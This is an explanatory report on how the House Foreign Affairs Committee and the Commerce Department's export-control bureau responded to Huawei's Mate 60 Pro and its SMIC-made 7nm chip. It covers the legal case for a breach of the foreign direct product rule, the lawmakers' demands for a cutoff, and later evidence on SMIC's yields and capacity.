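# The House Foreign Affairs Committee's response to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro and its SMIC 7nm chip

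## The phone, the chip and the export rules of August 2023

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom networks, began selling the Mate 60 Pro smartphone on August 29, 2023. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's top chipmaker, made its processor. Both companies were under US export restrictions, Huawei since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. The restrictions on SMIC were meant partly to keep it from making chips this advanced.

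The House Foreign Affairs Committee (HFAC) writes and oversees export-control law in the House. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and its chairman at the time, said within days that SMIC seemed to have broken US rules. By mid-September he and other Republicans were asking the Commerce Department to cut off Huawei and SMIC and to revoke the licenses that let American suppliers sell to them. The committee could not order these steps. They were up to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, decides on licenses and enforces both.

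### The phone and the teardown

Huawei launched the phone without warning, opening presales in its online store around noon at 6,999 yuan, about $960 (Deng, *Huawei surprises with presales of its latest Mate handset*). The company promoted satellite calls but gave no details about the processor or the network standard, which a phone maker would normally advertise. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China at the time. Fortune (2023) treated the timing as a coincidence.

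The details came from TechInsights, a firm with a laboratory in Ottawa that takes electronics apart and examines the chips inside. It shared its report with Reuters on Monday, September 4, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). The processor was the Kirin 9000S, designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. TechInsights judged that SMIC had made it, based on identifying features on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. The analysts then measured the spacing of the transistor gates, of the fins that form the transistors, and of the lowest layers of metal wiring. The structures were finer than those of SMIC's 14-nanometer process and coarser than those the firm had seen in 5-nanometer chips, so it concluded that this was a 7-nanometer (7nm) chip.

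"7nm" names a manufacturing generation rather than the size of any one part of the chip. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. By that measure, the Kirin 9000S was less advanced than Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000, a 5nm chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but it was a large advance for SMIC. SMIC made it with N+2, its second-generation 7nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes the phone as the first commercial use the firm had found of a Chinese process this advanced that could support a complete system-on-chip, including built-in memory.

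Measurements like these can identify a factory and a process generation, but not whose machines made the chip, when those machines reached China, or whether anyone held a license. The argument over whether US law was broken depends on those facts.

### Why a 7nm chip surprised Washington

Chipmakers print circuits with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and export bans have kept them out of China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light, and a single DUV exposure cannot print lines as close together as a 7nm chip needs. Factories can get around this limit with multiple patterning, which splits one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, so that the lines from one pass fall into the gaps left by another. Each extra pass takes time and has to line up with the rest.

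James, in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, pointed out that TSMC and Intel had already made 7nm products without EUV, though doing so means a longer production cycle and probably more faulty chips. James argued that the press and politicians came to assume 7nm was impossible without EUV machines because the ban on them was such a prominent part of the sanctions. James also thought multiple patterning could take SMIC to 5nm and perhaps 3nm. SMIC's later N+3 process packs transistors more densely than N+2 but still falls well short of the leading 5nm processes, according to TechInsights measurements in heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*.

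US officials had their own reason for confidence. When BIS restricted SMIC in December 2020, a Commerce official told reporters that the company mostly made older kinds of chip and "certainly would need a U.S. tool" to reach 10nm and below (Export Compliance Daily, 2020). That may well have been true, but SMIC had the American tools it needed to make the Huawei chip. It relied heavily on equipment from the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials and the Dutch company ASML, and AJOT, carrying Bloomberg's later reporting, says the equipment reached China before the US and Dutch curbs on it took effect.

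Jim Lewis, a technology expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was not surprised by the chip. He told Semafor that the Chinese "were just faster than in the past" and that countries under tight export controls do not give up. He found it hard to believe, though not impossible, that SMIC had made the chip entirely on its own. David McQueen of the research firm ABI Research told CNN (2023) that he could not see where Huawei had found the other parts of a 5G phone, such as power amplifiers, switches and filters.

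### The rules in force

BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They cover American products and some foreign ones. The most sensitive items appear on the Commerce Control List. Everything else under the EAR is classed as EAR99, and most EAR99 items need no license unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted.

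BIS restricts sales to specific buyers by adding them to the Entity List. To add a company, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The government does not have to prove that the company broke a law. Suppliers can still sell to a listed company if they get a license. For Huawei and SMIC, they need one for almost anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. The effect of a listing depends on how BIS treats license applications. It refuses them under a "policy of denial" but can approve some under a "presumption of denial". Before August 2023, BIS had approved billions of dollars' worth of licenses for suppliers to Huawei and SMIC.

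Huawei went onto the list in May 2019. That left a gap, because a foreign factory could still use American equipment to make chips for Huawei, and those chips were often outside the EAR. BIS went after this in May 2020 by extending the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), which brings certain foreign-made goods under US license requirements. It widened the rule that August, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The wider version has two conditions:

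- The item is a direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is.
- The supplier knows that the item will go into something Huawei makes, buys or orders, or Huawei is a party to the deal.

An item that meets both conditions needs a license, no matter who designed it. The rule also covers transfers within a foreign country, so a sale from one Chinese company to another can require a U.S. license. One trade association asked BIS to exempt technology several generations old, and BIS refused.

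Accounts differ on how strictly BIS was supposed to treat license applications for Huawei. The August 2020 rule set a general presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for foreign-made items capable of supporting telecom equipment only below the 5G level. A report on BIS by the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee instead described a presumption of denial "only for items capable of supporting 5G". That description reads the rule loosely, but it is close to how the head of BIS, Under Secretary Alan Estevez, described the practice. He told the committee in February 2023 that the rule "allows things below 5G, below cloud level, to go", according to Bloomberg's *US Reviews Existing Huawei Export Licenses as Crackdown Deepens* (2023). He added that all of this was under review. A month earlier, a person familiar with the matter had described a coming policy of denial that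 would also cover 4G, Wi-Fi and cloud items, Euronews (2023) reported.

SMIC's license terms were easier than Huawei's. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed SMIC and ten related entities in December 2020, citing evidence of dealings with China's military industry. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) applied the presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology. Everything else got case-by-case review. Much of the equipment in a chip factory can serve an older production line as well as a 7nm one, so a supplier could argue that such a machine was not "uniquely required" and fell outside the presumption. The listing restricted sales to SMIC, and the FDPR separately limited what SMIC could make for Huawei.

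On October 7, 2022, BIS added controls on whole classes of technology. They covered chipmaking equipment and advanced chips for artificial intelligence, including graphics processors that American firms had been free to sell to China. James describes the aim of the equipment controls as holding Chinese factories to the 14nm generation or older. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to align their own equipment controls. A year after the October rules came out, McCaul and Gallagher (2023) complained to the White House that BIS had failed to update and enforce them, citing SMIC's progress as evidence.

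### What HFAC could do, and what only BIS could

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and can change them. Members had already tried to do so over Huawei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* lists bills that would have required the Commerce Department to certify certain conditions before taking the company off the Entity List, or to report to Congress on licenses involving Huawei. HFAC can also call officials to testify, as it did with Estevez at the February 2023 hearing. Section 1761(h) of ECRA lets certain committee leaders obtain otherwise confidential license data. McCaul released license totals for blacklisted Chinese companies on the day of the Estevez hearing, "on a bipartisan basis" according to HFAC's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023).

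Congress has no vote on export licenses or additions to the Entity List. BIS decides on license applications, which the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may also review. Disputes go first to a committee whose BIS chair has the final say in most cases, unless another department appeals. By the HFAC majority's count, fewer than 1% of the more than 41,000 applications that BIS processed in fiscal 2021 got that far. A separate panel of the same departments, also chaired by Commerce, adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote. BIS also brings civil penalty cases for violations, while the Justice Department brings criminal charges.

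For example, in 2021 McCaul urged Raimondo to list Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory chip maker. At a later hearing, he confronted Estevez with a YMTC chip from a Huawei phone, which he said proved a violation of the controls on Huawei. BIS listed the company in 2022. The HFAC majority staff describe this as a delay of nearly two years for something that "needed only the stroke of a pen". The case does not establish that McCaul's pressure led to the listing.

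### The first reactions, September 5 to 7

The White House responded first, on September 5, when a reporter asked National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan whether the phone proved that the export controls were failing or that someone was violating them. Sullivan declined to comment on the chip until the government had "more information about precisely its character and composition" (White House, 2023). He said that, whatever the answer, the United States should keep to a "small yard, high fence" approach, with strict controls on a narrow set of technologies and no general commercial break with China.

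On Wednesday, September 6, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, called for a complete cutoff. He chaired the House Select Committee on China, which was separate from McCaul's Foreign Affairs Committee and could investigate and recommend but not advance legislation. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker calls for end to all tech exports to Huawei, SMIC*, he argued that SMIC probably could not have made the chip without US technology and so may have violated the FDPR. He wanted to "end all U.S. technology exports to both Huawei and SMIC", which would have included the older technology that suppliers could still lawfully sell them.

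McCaul was in The Hague that day, leading a congressional delegation that was due to meet ASML on Thursday. Asked at the US embassy whether SMIC had violated sanctions, he said, "It sure looks like it did." Bloomberg's *China’s Top Chipmaker Appears to Have Violated Sanctions, US Congressman Says* (2023) noted that it was not publicly known whether SMIC held a US license to supply Huawei, which would have changed the answer, and that neither McCaul nor his committee had much direct influence over sanctions. Investors still took the risk seriously, and SMIC's shares fell by as much as 7.4% in Hong Kong and 8.6% in Shanghai.

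By Thursday, September 7, McCaul had told Semafor that HFAC would request a briefing from BIS. On September 14, he joined the call for a complete cutoff in a letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) to Estevez that Gallagher and eight other members also signed. BIS had still not confirmed that the chip was 7nm. Its spokesperson told Radio Free Asia (2023) on September 15 that the bureau was seeking more information on the "purported 7nm chip".

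All ten signers were Republicans. That first week, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Semafor that he was "very concerned" and that more sanctions might be necessary. The first Semafor and Bloomberg reports did not quote any HFAC Democrat, not even Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's ranking Democrat, so his view of the phone is unclear. He may have had no objection to McCaul's line, or he may have preferred, like the White House, to wait for the facts about the chip.

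## Whether the chip showed a breach of US export law

The ten Republicans who wrote to Estevez on September 14, 2023 made their legal case in one sentence. Citing the "ubiquity of U.S. origin technology throughout the semiconductor supply chain", the House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman and his colleagues concluded that reports about the phone "suggest a violation of U.S. export control regulations". Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

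1. SMIC made the chip for Huawei.
2. SMIC used American technology, software or equipment of the kinds that the FDPR covers.
3. The FDPR therefore required a license before SMIC could supply the chip.
4. Nobody had such a license.

The signers generalized about the industry instead of giving evidence about SMIC's factory, and they did not discuss whether anyone held a license. Better evidence came out over the next two and a half years.

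### Who made the chip, and with whose machines

TechInsights' examination of the die is the main public evidence that SMIC made the chip. Senator Marco Rubio wrote to the Commerce Department on the same day as the House members but was more cautious about what Huawei and SMIC had achieved. Rubio (2023) left open whether the phone was a real breakthrough or the companies had relied on stockpiles or on "older, uneconomical processes". The rule on Huawei has no exception for chips that are expensive to make, so an uneconomical process would not change the legal question.

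Two sources link the chip to American machines, but they do not fully agree. In *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, Koc and Hawkins (2024) reported in March 2024 that SMIC used Applied Materials and Lam Research tools for this chip. They relied on unnamed people, and neither the companies nor BIS would confirm the report.

BIS disclosed much more two years later, in a penalty case against Applied Materials. According to the bureau's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), SMIC bought 180 of the company's tools between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and many are still running. BIS did not say which of them, if any, were used on the 7nm line. Still, it would be surprising if SMIC had kept American equipment out of its most advanced process, because, as Koc and Hawkins noted, Chinese toolmakers could not yet match the range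 or sophistication of their American rivals.

### What the rule required

In February 2022, BIS gathered its foreign direct product rules into section 734.9 of the EAR (Federal Register, 2022), so the text was in force when the phone came out. Paragraph (e)(1) is the part that applies to Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* define a "major component" of a plant as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine based on the listed US technology is therefore enough to bring a chip under the rule, even if the machine was made outside the United States.

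The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how it interprets the foreign direct product rule in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of questions and answers for companies. The rule binds non-US companies. Wafers and chips made on the relevant equipment are "clearly covered", and that equipment includes American machines in class 3B991, a lightly controlled category of chipmaking equipment. BIS also said the license requirement would apply to a chip that a company such as Huawei designed and someone else tested on a 3B991 machine. Most of the 180 tools that Applied Materials sold to SMIC were classified as either 3B991 or EAR99.

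The supplier must also know that Huawei is involved. SMIC probably did, because a Huawei subsidiary designed the processor. Selling through a middleman would not have protected SMIC if it knew the chips were going to Huawei.

If SMIC made the Kirin 9000S with even one essential machine covered by US export rules, it needed a license to supply the chip to Huawei. This is the strongest part of the lawmakers' case, and it doesn't depend on secret information.

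### Whether anyone had a license

BIS keeps license decisions confidential, so the public cannot check directly whether it licensed the chip. SMIC might not have needed to apply for a license itself, because BIS lets one company in a supply chain rely on another's license. But to license the main processor of a 5G phone, BIS would have had to set aside the presumption of denial written for Huawei.

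What Estevez later told HFAC is the best public clue to whether an undisclosed license existed. He ran the agency that would have issued it, and he did not mention one when McCaul asked him whether SMIC had broken the rules. If he had known of a valid license, he could easily have cited it and said no. That omission makes an undisclosed license look improbable, though it does not prove there was none.

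### Three different breaches

Lawmakers tended to speak of at least three possible violations as if they were one, though each could be proved without the others. A supplier might have shipped tools to SMIC without a license. SMIC might have obtained tools under a license and then put them to a forbidden use. Or SMIC might have supplied Huawei with a chip that the FDPR covered, regardless of how it got its tools.

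BIS has established several times that companies sold tools without a license. The largest case is Applied Materials. In September 2020, BIS wrote to tell the company that certain sales to SMIC now needed a license, and that December it put SMIC on the Entity List. Applied Materials applied for licenses, but worried that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while the applications were pending. It began partly building ion implanters, machines used in making chips, in Massachusetts and sending them with nearly all the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary finished and tested the machines, then shipped them to SMIC. One manager told staff the company had to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. The company's trade compliance group believed that the Korean work "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods, a test that comes from customs law and does not appear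 in the EAR.

Applied Materials admitted 56 violations, two of them attempts, and agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252.5 million, twice the value of the equipment. After the listing, its implanters went to SMIC units including Semiconductor Manufacturing South China Corporation (SMIC South), which McCaul later identified as the source of the 7nm chip. BIS did not connect the implanters to that chip.

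BIS also settled smaller cases over SMIC. The German firm Exyte paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had caused unlicensed transfers to SMIC inside China, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The research company Kharon (2026) counted two more settlements over SMIC that spring, with Solventum and Coastal PVA Technology. In all four cases BIS penalized a company that had supplied SMIC, not SMIC itself.

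### The reply that SMIC already had the tools

The usual defense is that SMIC bought its equipment before the rules tightened in October 2022, as some of Koc and Hawkins's sources said.

The fact that SMIC bought tools before October 2022 only partly clears its suppliers. Most of the tools that Applied Materials sold between 2016 and 2020 needed no license at the time. But the US added SMIC to the Entity List almost two years before the October 2022 controls, and from then on any American tool it bought needed a license. Applied Materials completed 54 illegal shipments to SMIC between March 2021 and June 2022.

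A machine exported legally to Shanghai in 2017 could still produce chips in 2023 that SMIC could not legally supply to Huawei without a license, because the license requirement applies to the chip and paragraph (e)(1) has no exception for chips made on old machines. When BIS widened the Huawei rule in August 2020, it included a transition period only for items already in production by August 17 that shipped before September 14 of that year. BIS also told companies that the FDPR did not require a license to service or repair equipment exported lawfully before the change, but this did not exempt the chips that the equipment later produced.

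### "Potentially, yes"

At an HFAC hearing on March 21, 2024, McCaul asked Estevez whether SMIC had violated the export rules. "Potentially, yes," Estevez said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says*. McCaul replied, "I'm not a scientist, but I would say they did." Estevez said BIS shared the concern but would not say whether it was investigating SMIC, because he could not discuss "investigations that may or may not be" under way.

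Nearly seven months after the teardown, Estevez was also still hedging on who had made the chip. "We'll assume that it was SMIC," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SMIC 'Potentially' Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says* (2024). Even so, SMIC's shares fell by as much as 5.5% in Hong Kong.

Estevez's answer went further than the White House had in September 2023, when Sullivan would not discuss the chip at all. But it was not a finding, and Estevez did not say which rule he had in mind. He pointed out that SMIC had obtained tools before BIS updated its chip controls in October 2023. That timing is relevant to the tool sales but does not excuse the supply of chips to Huawei. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release, *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China* (2024), did not mention SMIC and featured a different answer from Estevez, about restricting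 whole sectors rather than individual companies.

### McCaul's letter of November 2024

McCaul returned to the subject in a letter to Estevez on November 4, 2024, which was mostly about diversion. McCaul (2024) wrote that BIS presumed it would deny licenses for SMIC South but placed few restrictions on the rest of the company. BIS might therefore block a tool from going to SMIC South but approve the same tool for the building next door. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, he wrote that the two buildings might share a "wafer bridge", an enclosed link that carries wafers between factories. He added that Chinese law allowed the government to compel a transfer regardless of the license's terms.

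McCaul called SMIC South's progress "a smoking gun", arguing that SMIC South would not have the American tools and parts it needed if SMIC were following its licenses strictly. That does not follow, because SMIC could have equipped the line without diverting licensed goods. It could have used tools it bought before 2020, when most needed no license, or machines that suppliers shipped illegally, as Applied Materials did. His stronger argument was that SMIC South kept improving, since a factory cut off from new parts ought to struggle over time. But SMIC may have stockpiled parts, as he suggested, and it could have done so lawfully.

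McCaul asked BIS to immediately begin end-use checks on every SMIC facility in China, including SMIC South. If China did not immediately agree to a full audit of SMIC's sites and books, he wanted BIS to pause all existing SMIC licenses until officials could enter the sites and certify to Congress that no diversion was taking place. Commerce said only that it had received the letter and would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to Export Compliance Daily's *McCaul Seeks Probe of SMIC's Compliance With US Export Controls*.

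### Why BIS could not simply go and look

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to confirm that an exported item is where the license says it should be, and in the use the license allows. In China, these visits take place under a classified agreement from 2004. The majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee set out its main limits in their report on BIS:

- China has to accept each request.
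- US officials must submit a request within 180 days of shipment. Elsewhere, they can often carry out checks for up to five years.
- More than 100 days can pass between a request and the visit.

Between 2016 and 2021, US officers made an average of 55 checks a year in China, equal to less than 1.5% of the roughly 4,000 active licenses. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official, told the staff that the agreement "serves as an invitation for diversion".

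These figures show that BIS could verify little, but they don't show how much diversion there was. The staff went further and recommended that officials presume every Chinese company will divert what it buys. That presumption may be sensible for licensing, but it cannot establish that SMIC diverted a particular machine.

The 180-day limit was a serious obstacle to what McCaul wanted. Any tool that helped make the first Mate 60 Pro chips must have reached SMIC before the phone went on sale on August 29, 2023, so the time to request a check on it had expired by late February 2024, more than eight months before he wrote. Tools that SMIC bought without a license had no license terms to check. And if factories share a wafer bridge, an inspector could find a machine where it was supposed to be while SMIC used it on wafers bound for the restricted line. McCaul was in effect asking for a new and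 much broader right of inspection, using the existing licenses as leverage.

### The demand for criminal charges

The September 2023 letter also asked for criminal charges against executives of SMIC and Huawei. It did not name the executives or describe anything they had done. The signers sent copies to the secretaries of Commerce, State, Energy and Defense, but not to the attorney general, whose department would have had to bring the case.

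A criminal conviction requires proof of "willfulness", which broadly means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. HFAC's majority staff called this standard "nearly insurmountable" and wanted Congress to replace it. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving willfulness. Applied Materials' misreading of the law did not save it from a civil penalty, but a mistake of that kind would give a criminal defendant a possible defense. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) noted that the government seemed to have stopped short of criminal charges, even though the company had disclosed grand jury subpoenas.

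SMIC's executives might find it harder to plead ignorance, because the Huawei rule was public and well known in the industry. But it would be hard to prove what a particular person knew and approved. BIS could quote Applied Materials' internal emails because the company had handed them over, whereas SMIC's records and managers are in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

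HFAC's staff used the case of Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, to illustrate weak enforcement. The case is also the closest precedent for one against SMIC, because Seagate's offense was supplying Huawei with goods that the FDPR covered. In September 2020 Seagate said it did not think it needed a license and kept selling, while its competitor Western Digital stopped. In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million, payable over five years, for sales worth more than $1 billion. Some observers told the staff that a penalty this small might encourage companies to break the rules and negotiate later. BIS was much tougher on Applied Materials, at least in proportion to the sales. But both companies were American and had a strong interest in settling with the agency that controls their exports.

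By December 2026, the US government had announced no charges or penalties against SMIC, Huawei or their executives over the Mate 60 Pro chip. It was still bringing criminal export cases against people it could arrest. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

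SMIC could still be under investigation. BIS penalized Applied Materials more than three and a half years after the last violation in that case. The Commerce and Justice departments also don't usually comment on open investigations, and the Department of Justice (2026) presented their November 2026 update on the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, as an exception.

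## The demand to cut off Huawei and SMIC, and what became of it

On September 14, 2023, McCaul and nine other Republicans sent Estevez a letter with seven demands. The first six would have ended nearly all American business with Huawei and SMIC, and the last was for criminal charges. The signers also asked for a briefing by September 28 from BIS and the export control offices at Defense, State and Energy. Four of them were HFAC leaders: McCaul, Vice Chair Ann Wagner, and the subcommittee chairs Young Kim and Brian Mast. Another four came from the Energy and Commerce Committee. *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's accompanying press release, puts "blatant" before "violation," but the letter does not.

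### Why a listing is not a cutoff

Huawei and SMIC were already on the Entity List, but suppliers could still sell to them with a license. A listing also doesn't stop Americans from buying a listed company's products. The trade newsletter WTTL, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that SMIC got $1.5 billion, a fifth of its 2022 revenue, from American chip designers such as Qualcomm.

A weakness of naming companies one by one is that a Chinese group can set up a new company faster than BIS can list it. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites an example from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei factory in Dongguan legally bought the kinds of etching, deposition and inspection machines that SMIC needed. The United States had not restricted those machines for all of China,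 and SiEn and Pensun told their American suppliers that they would only make chips less advanced than 14nm.

### What the September demands would have added

The first demand in the letter that the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published was for full blocking sanctions, the strongest measure it sought. These would have frozen the two companies' US assets and barred Americans from dealing with them, as buyers or sellers, whether or not the goods were subject to the EAR. The signers wanted a new sanctions program for Chinese companies that flout US technology controls, under the emergency powers law that presidents normally use for sanctions. Estevez could not create one. The president would have to do that, and the Treasury Department would enforce it.

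The second demand was to bar imports of chips made by SMIC. The signers cited 19 U.S.C. 1864, under which the president can restrict imports from anyone who violates national security export controls. They were therefore assuming a violation that BIS had not yet found. An import bar would still have let American designers have SMIC make chips for sale in China.

Next, the signers wanted every Huawei and SMIC subsidiary on the Entity List with an FDPR designation. Huawei already had this designation, but for SMIC it would have been a major change, because it could have required licenses for Dutch or Japanese machines made with American technology, even if no American company was involved in the sale.

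The fourth and fifth demands were for a policy of denial covering everything subject to the EAR. For Huawei, that would have ended the licensing of technology below the 5G level. The policy would also have applied to Honor, the phone brand Huawei sold in 2020. For SMIC, it would have covered supplies for even its oldest production lines. The sixth demand, to revoke existing licenses, was needed because a new policy of denial would normally affect only later applications.

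### The letter to Jake Sullivan

Three weeks later, on October 6, McCaul and Gallagher bypassed Estevez and wrote to Sullivan. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they wrote that SMIC's recent advances suggested BIS was not following White House policy. They blamed the officials who write the rules and decide on licenses, not export controls themselves, and said BIS was more willing to listen to the companies it regulates than to elected lawmakers.

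They traced the problem to 2007, when BIS made SMIC a "validated end-user", a status that lets an approved foreign company receive certain goods without individual licenses. In 2015 BIS lifted controls on some chipmaking tools, including lithography machines, and in 2020 it listed SMIC on terms they called "loophole-riddled". BIS made those decisions under three presidents, two of them Republicans, so this history doesn't show that the Biden administration was unusually lax.

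The letter also describes SMIC as "more advanced than any current U.S.-based foundry". That is true only if "foundry" means a company that mainly makes chips for others, because Intel had already made 7nm-class chips, mostly for itself.

McCaul and Gallagher demanded four immediate actions. They wanted BIS to update the October 2022 rules, issue them in final form, and require licenses for cloud computing, since a Chinese company could rent time on chips it could not legally buy. They also repeated the call for full blocking sanctions.

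The last demand concerned the Unverified List of foreign companies that BIS has been unable to check. McCaul and Gallagher said a rule "requires" BIS to move a company to the Entity List automatically if no end-use check takes place within 60 days. BIS had instead removed 27 companies in August 2023, after an average of 728 days on the list. But Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for Swift Update to China Chip Controls* says the policy *allows* the transfer. If so, BIS had chosen not to use a power, which is a less serious charge than breaking its own rule.

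The two chairmen also asked why Raimondo seemed to have changed her mind about SMIC. In September she had told a House hearing that she was "upset" about the phone but that "we have no evidence they can produce 7 nanometers at scale", according to the Washington Examiner's *'Upset' Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips 'at scale'*. On October 4 she told senators that the reports about the chip were "incredibly disturbing", as quoted in Lim (2023), *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*. McCaul and Gallagher, who quoted her as saying "deeply disturbing", wanted a classified briefing on the intelligence behind the change.

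Raimondo's view may not have changed. She had been unhappy about the chip from the start, and a chip can be disturbing even if the factory can't make many of them. The more important question was how many SMIC could make, and in 2023 nobody outside China seemed to have a good answer.

### The case against a cutoff

Neither letter addressed the usual objections to a cutoff, such as that American companies would lose sales to foreign competitors, as Applied Materials feared while its SMIC licenses were pending, or that China would have a strong reason to build its own replacements. Zhang Tengjun of the China Institute of International Studies, quoted by Asia Times, called further sanctions a "lose-lose situation" and expected the Biden administration to agree.

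Some evidence supports the worry about self-reliance. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) described how losing Western chip-design software forced Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities to write their own. Huawei has since shipped several phone processors without the Western software.

But in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a report in China's state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) quoted observers who said that China's shift to domestic chips was irreversible whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. If they are right, continued American sales bring in money but don't keep China dependent for long.

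The lawmakers answered mainly on security grounds. They wrote that both companies supported China's military, and McCaul and Gallagher argued that years of half-measures had helped SMIC catch up. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Urging Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network* later made the best version of the case, pointing out that Huawei's new chip factories still depended on large amounts of American equipment and that the United States could still withhold it. The FDPR designation for SMIC at least partly addressed the concern about foreign competitors, though it would have worked far better with Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

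The dispute is therefore largely about how quickly SMIC could replace what it lost. American leverage over its sales has already shrunk. By Ma's account, US customers supplied 7.8% of SMIC's record $3.19 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $250 million. That share is well below the one-fifth reported for 2022, even allowing for differences in how the two figures were compiled. Blocking sanctions would still hurt SMIC, but its home market could offset more of the loss.

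### Estevez's forecast

Estevez gave HFAC a different reason for patience in March 2024. He said SMIC's 7nm process had a low yield, meaning a large share of the chips on each wafer did not work, and that no commercial company could sustain it. He also said SMIC's existing tools "will ossify over time" and the process "will be degraded", according to Export Compliance Daily. This was reasonable, since a production line should get worse without new parts and expert service.

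SMIC's process improved. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's N+3 process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner measured its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses EUV machines. SMIC reached that density without EUV, at a higher cost, by using quadruple patterning to print the finest metal layer. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the chips in three-year-old Android flagships and uses much more power than its current rivals.

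Yield is harder to judge, because SMIC doesn't publish it. Most public estimates concern the Ascend 910C, a Huawei processor for artificial intelligence:

- The Center for Strategic and International Studies put SMIC's 7nm yield at about 20% for fully functional chips, according to Wccftech.
- An analyst at Mizuho Securities estimated about 30% for the 910C in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).
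- Industry sources told the Financial Times that the figure had reached nearly 40% and that the Ascend line was profitable for the first time, as relayed by Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*.

SMIC's yields on phone chips are probably better than these numbers imply. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any is roughly *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter and *A* is the area of the die. According to the research group Epoch AI, the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each. Ahmad and Wagner measured the Kirin 9030 at only about 140 square millimeters, and the earlier Kirin 9020, made on the same N+2 process as the 910C, is almost the same size. A 40% yield on the 910C's dies implies about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, which would mean a yield of about 82% on a Kirin-sized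 chip. Even a 20% yield on the larger dies would imply about 71% on the Kirin. This model is crude and ignores packaging losses, but it shows how a process with poor yields on large AI chips can still be quite usable for phones.

Huawei announced in October 2026 that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. A newer chip, the Kirin 9050, was in mass production by then.

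Huawei's AI chips are a weaker test of SMIC's abilities, partly because a teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. It thinks the main limit on Huawei's output is now high-bandwidth memory rather than SMIC's factories, and it expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

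Estimates of SMIC's total capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts output for all of China at fewer than 20,000, apparently also per month. The difference between capacity and output doesn't seem enough to explain the gap.

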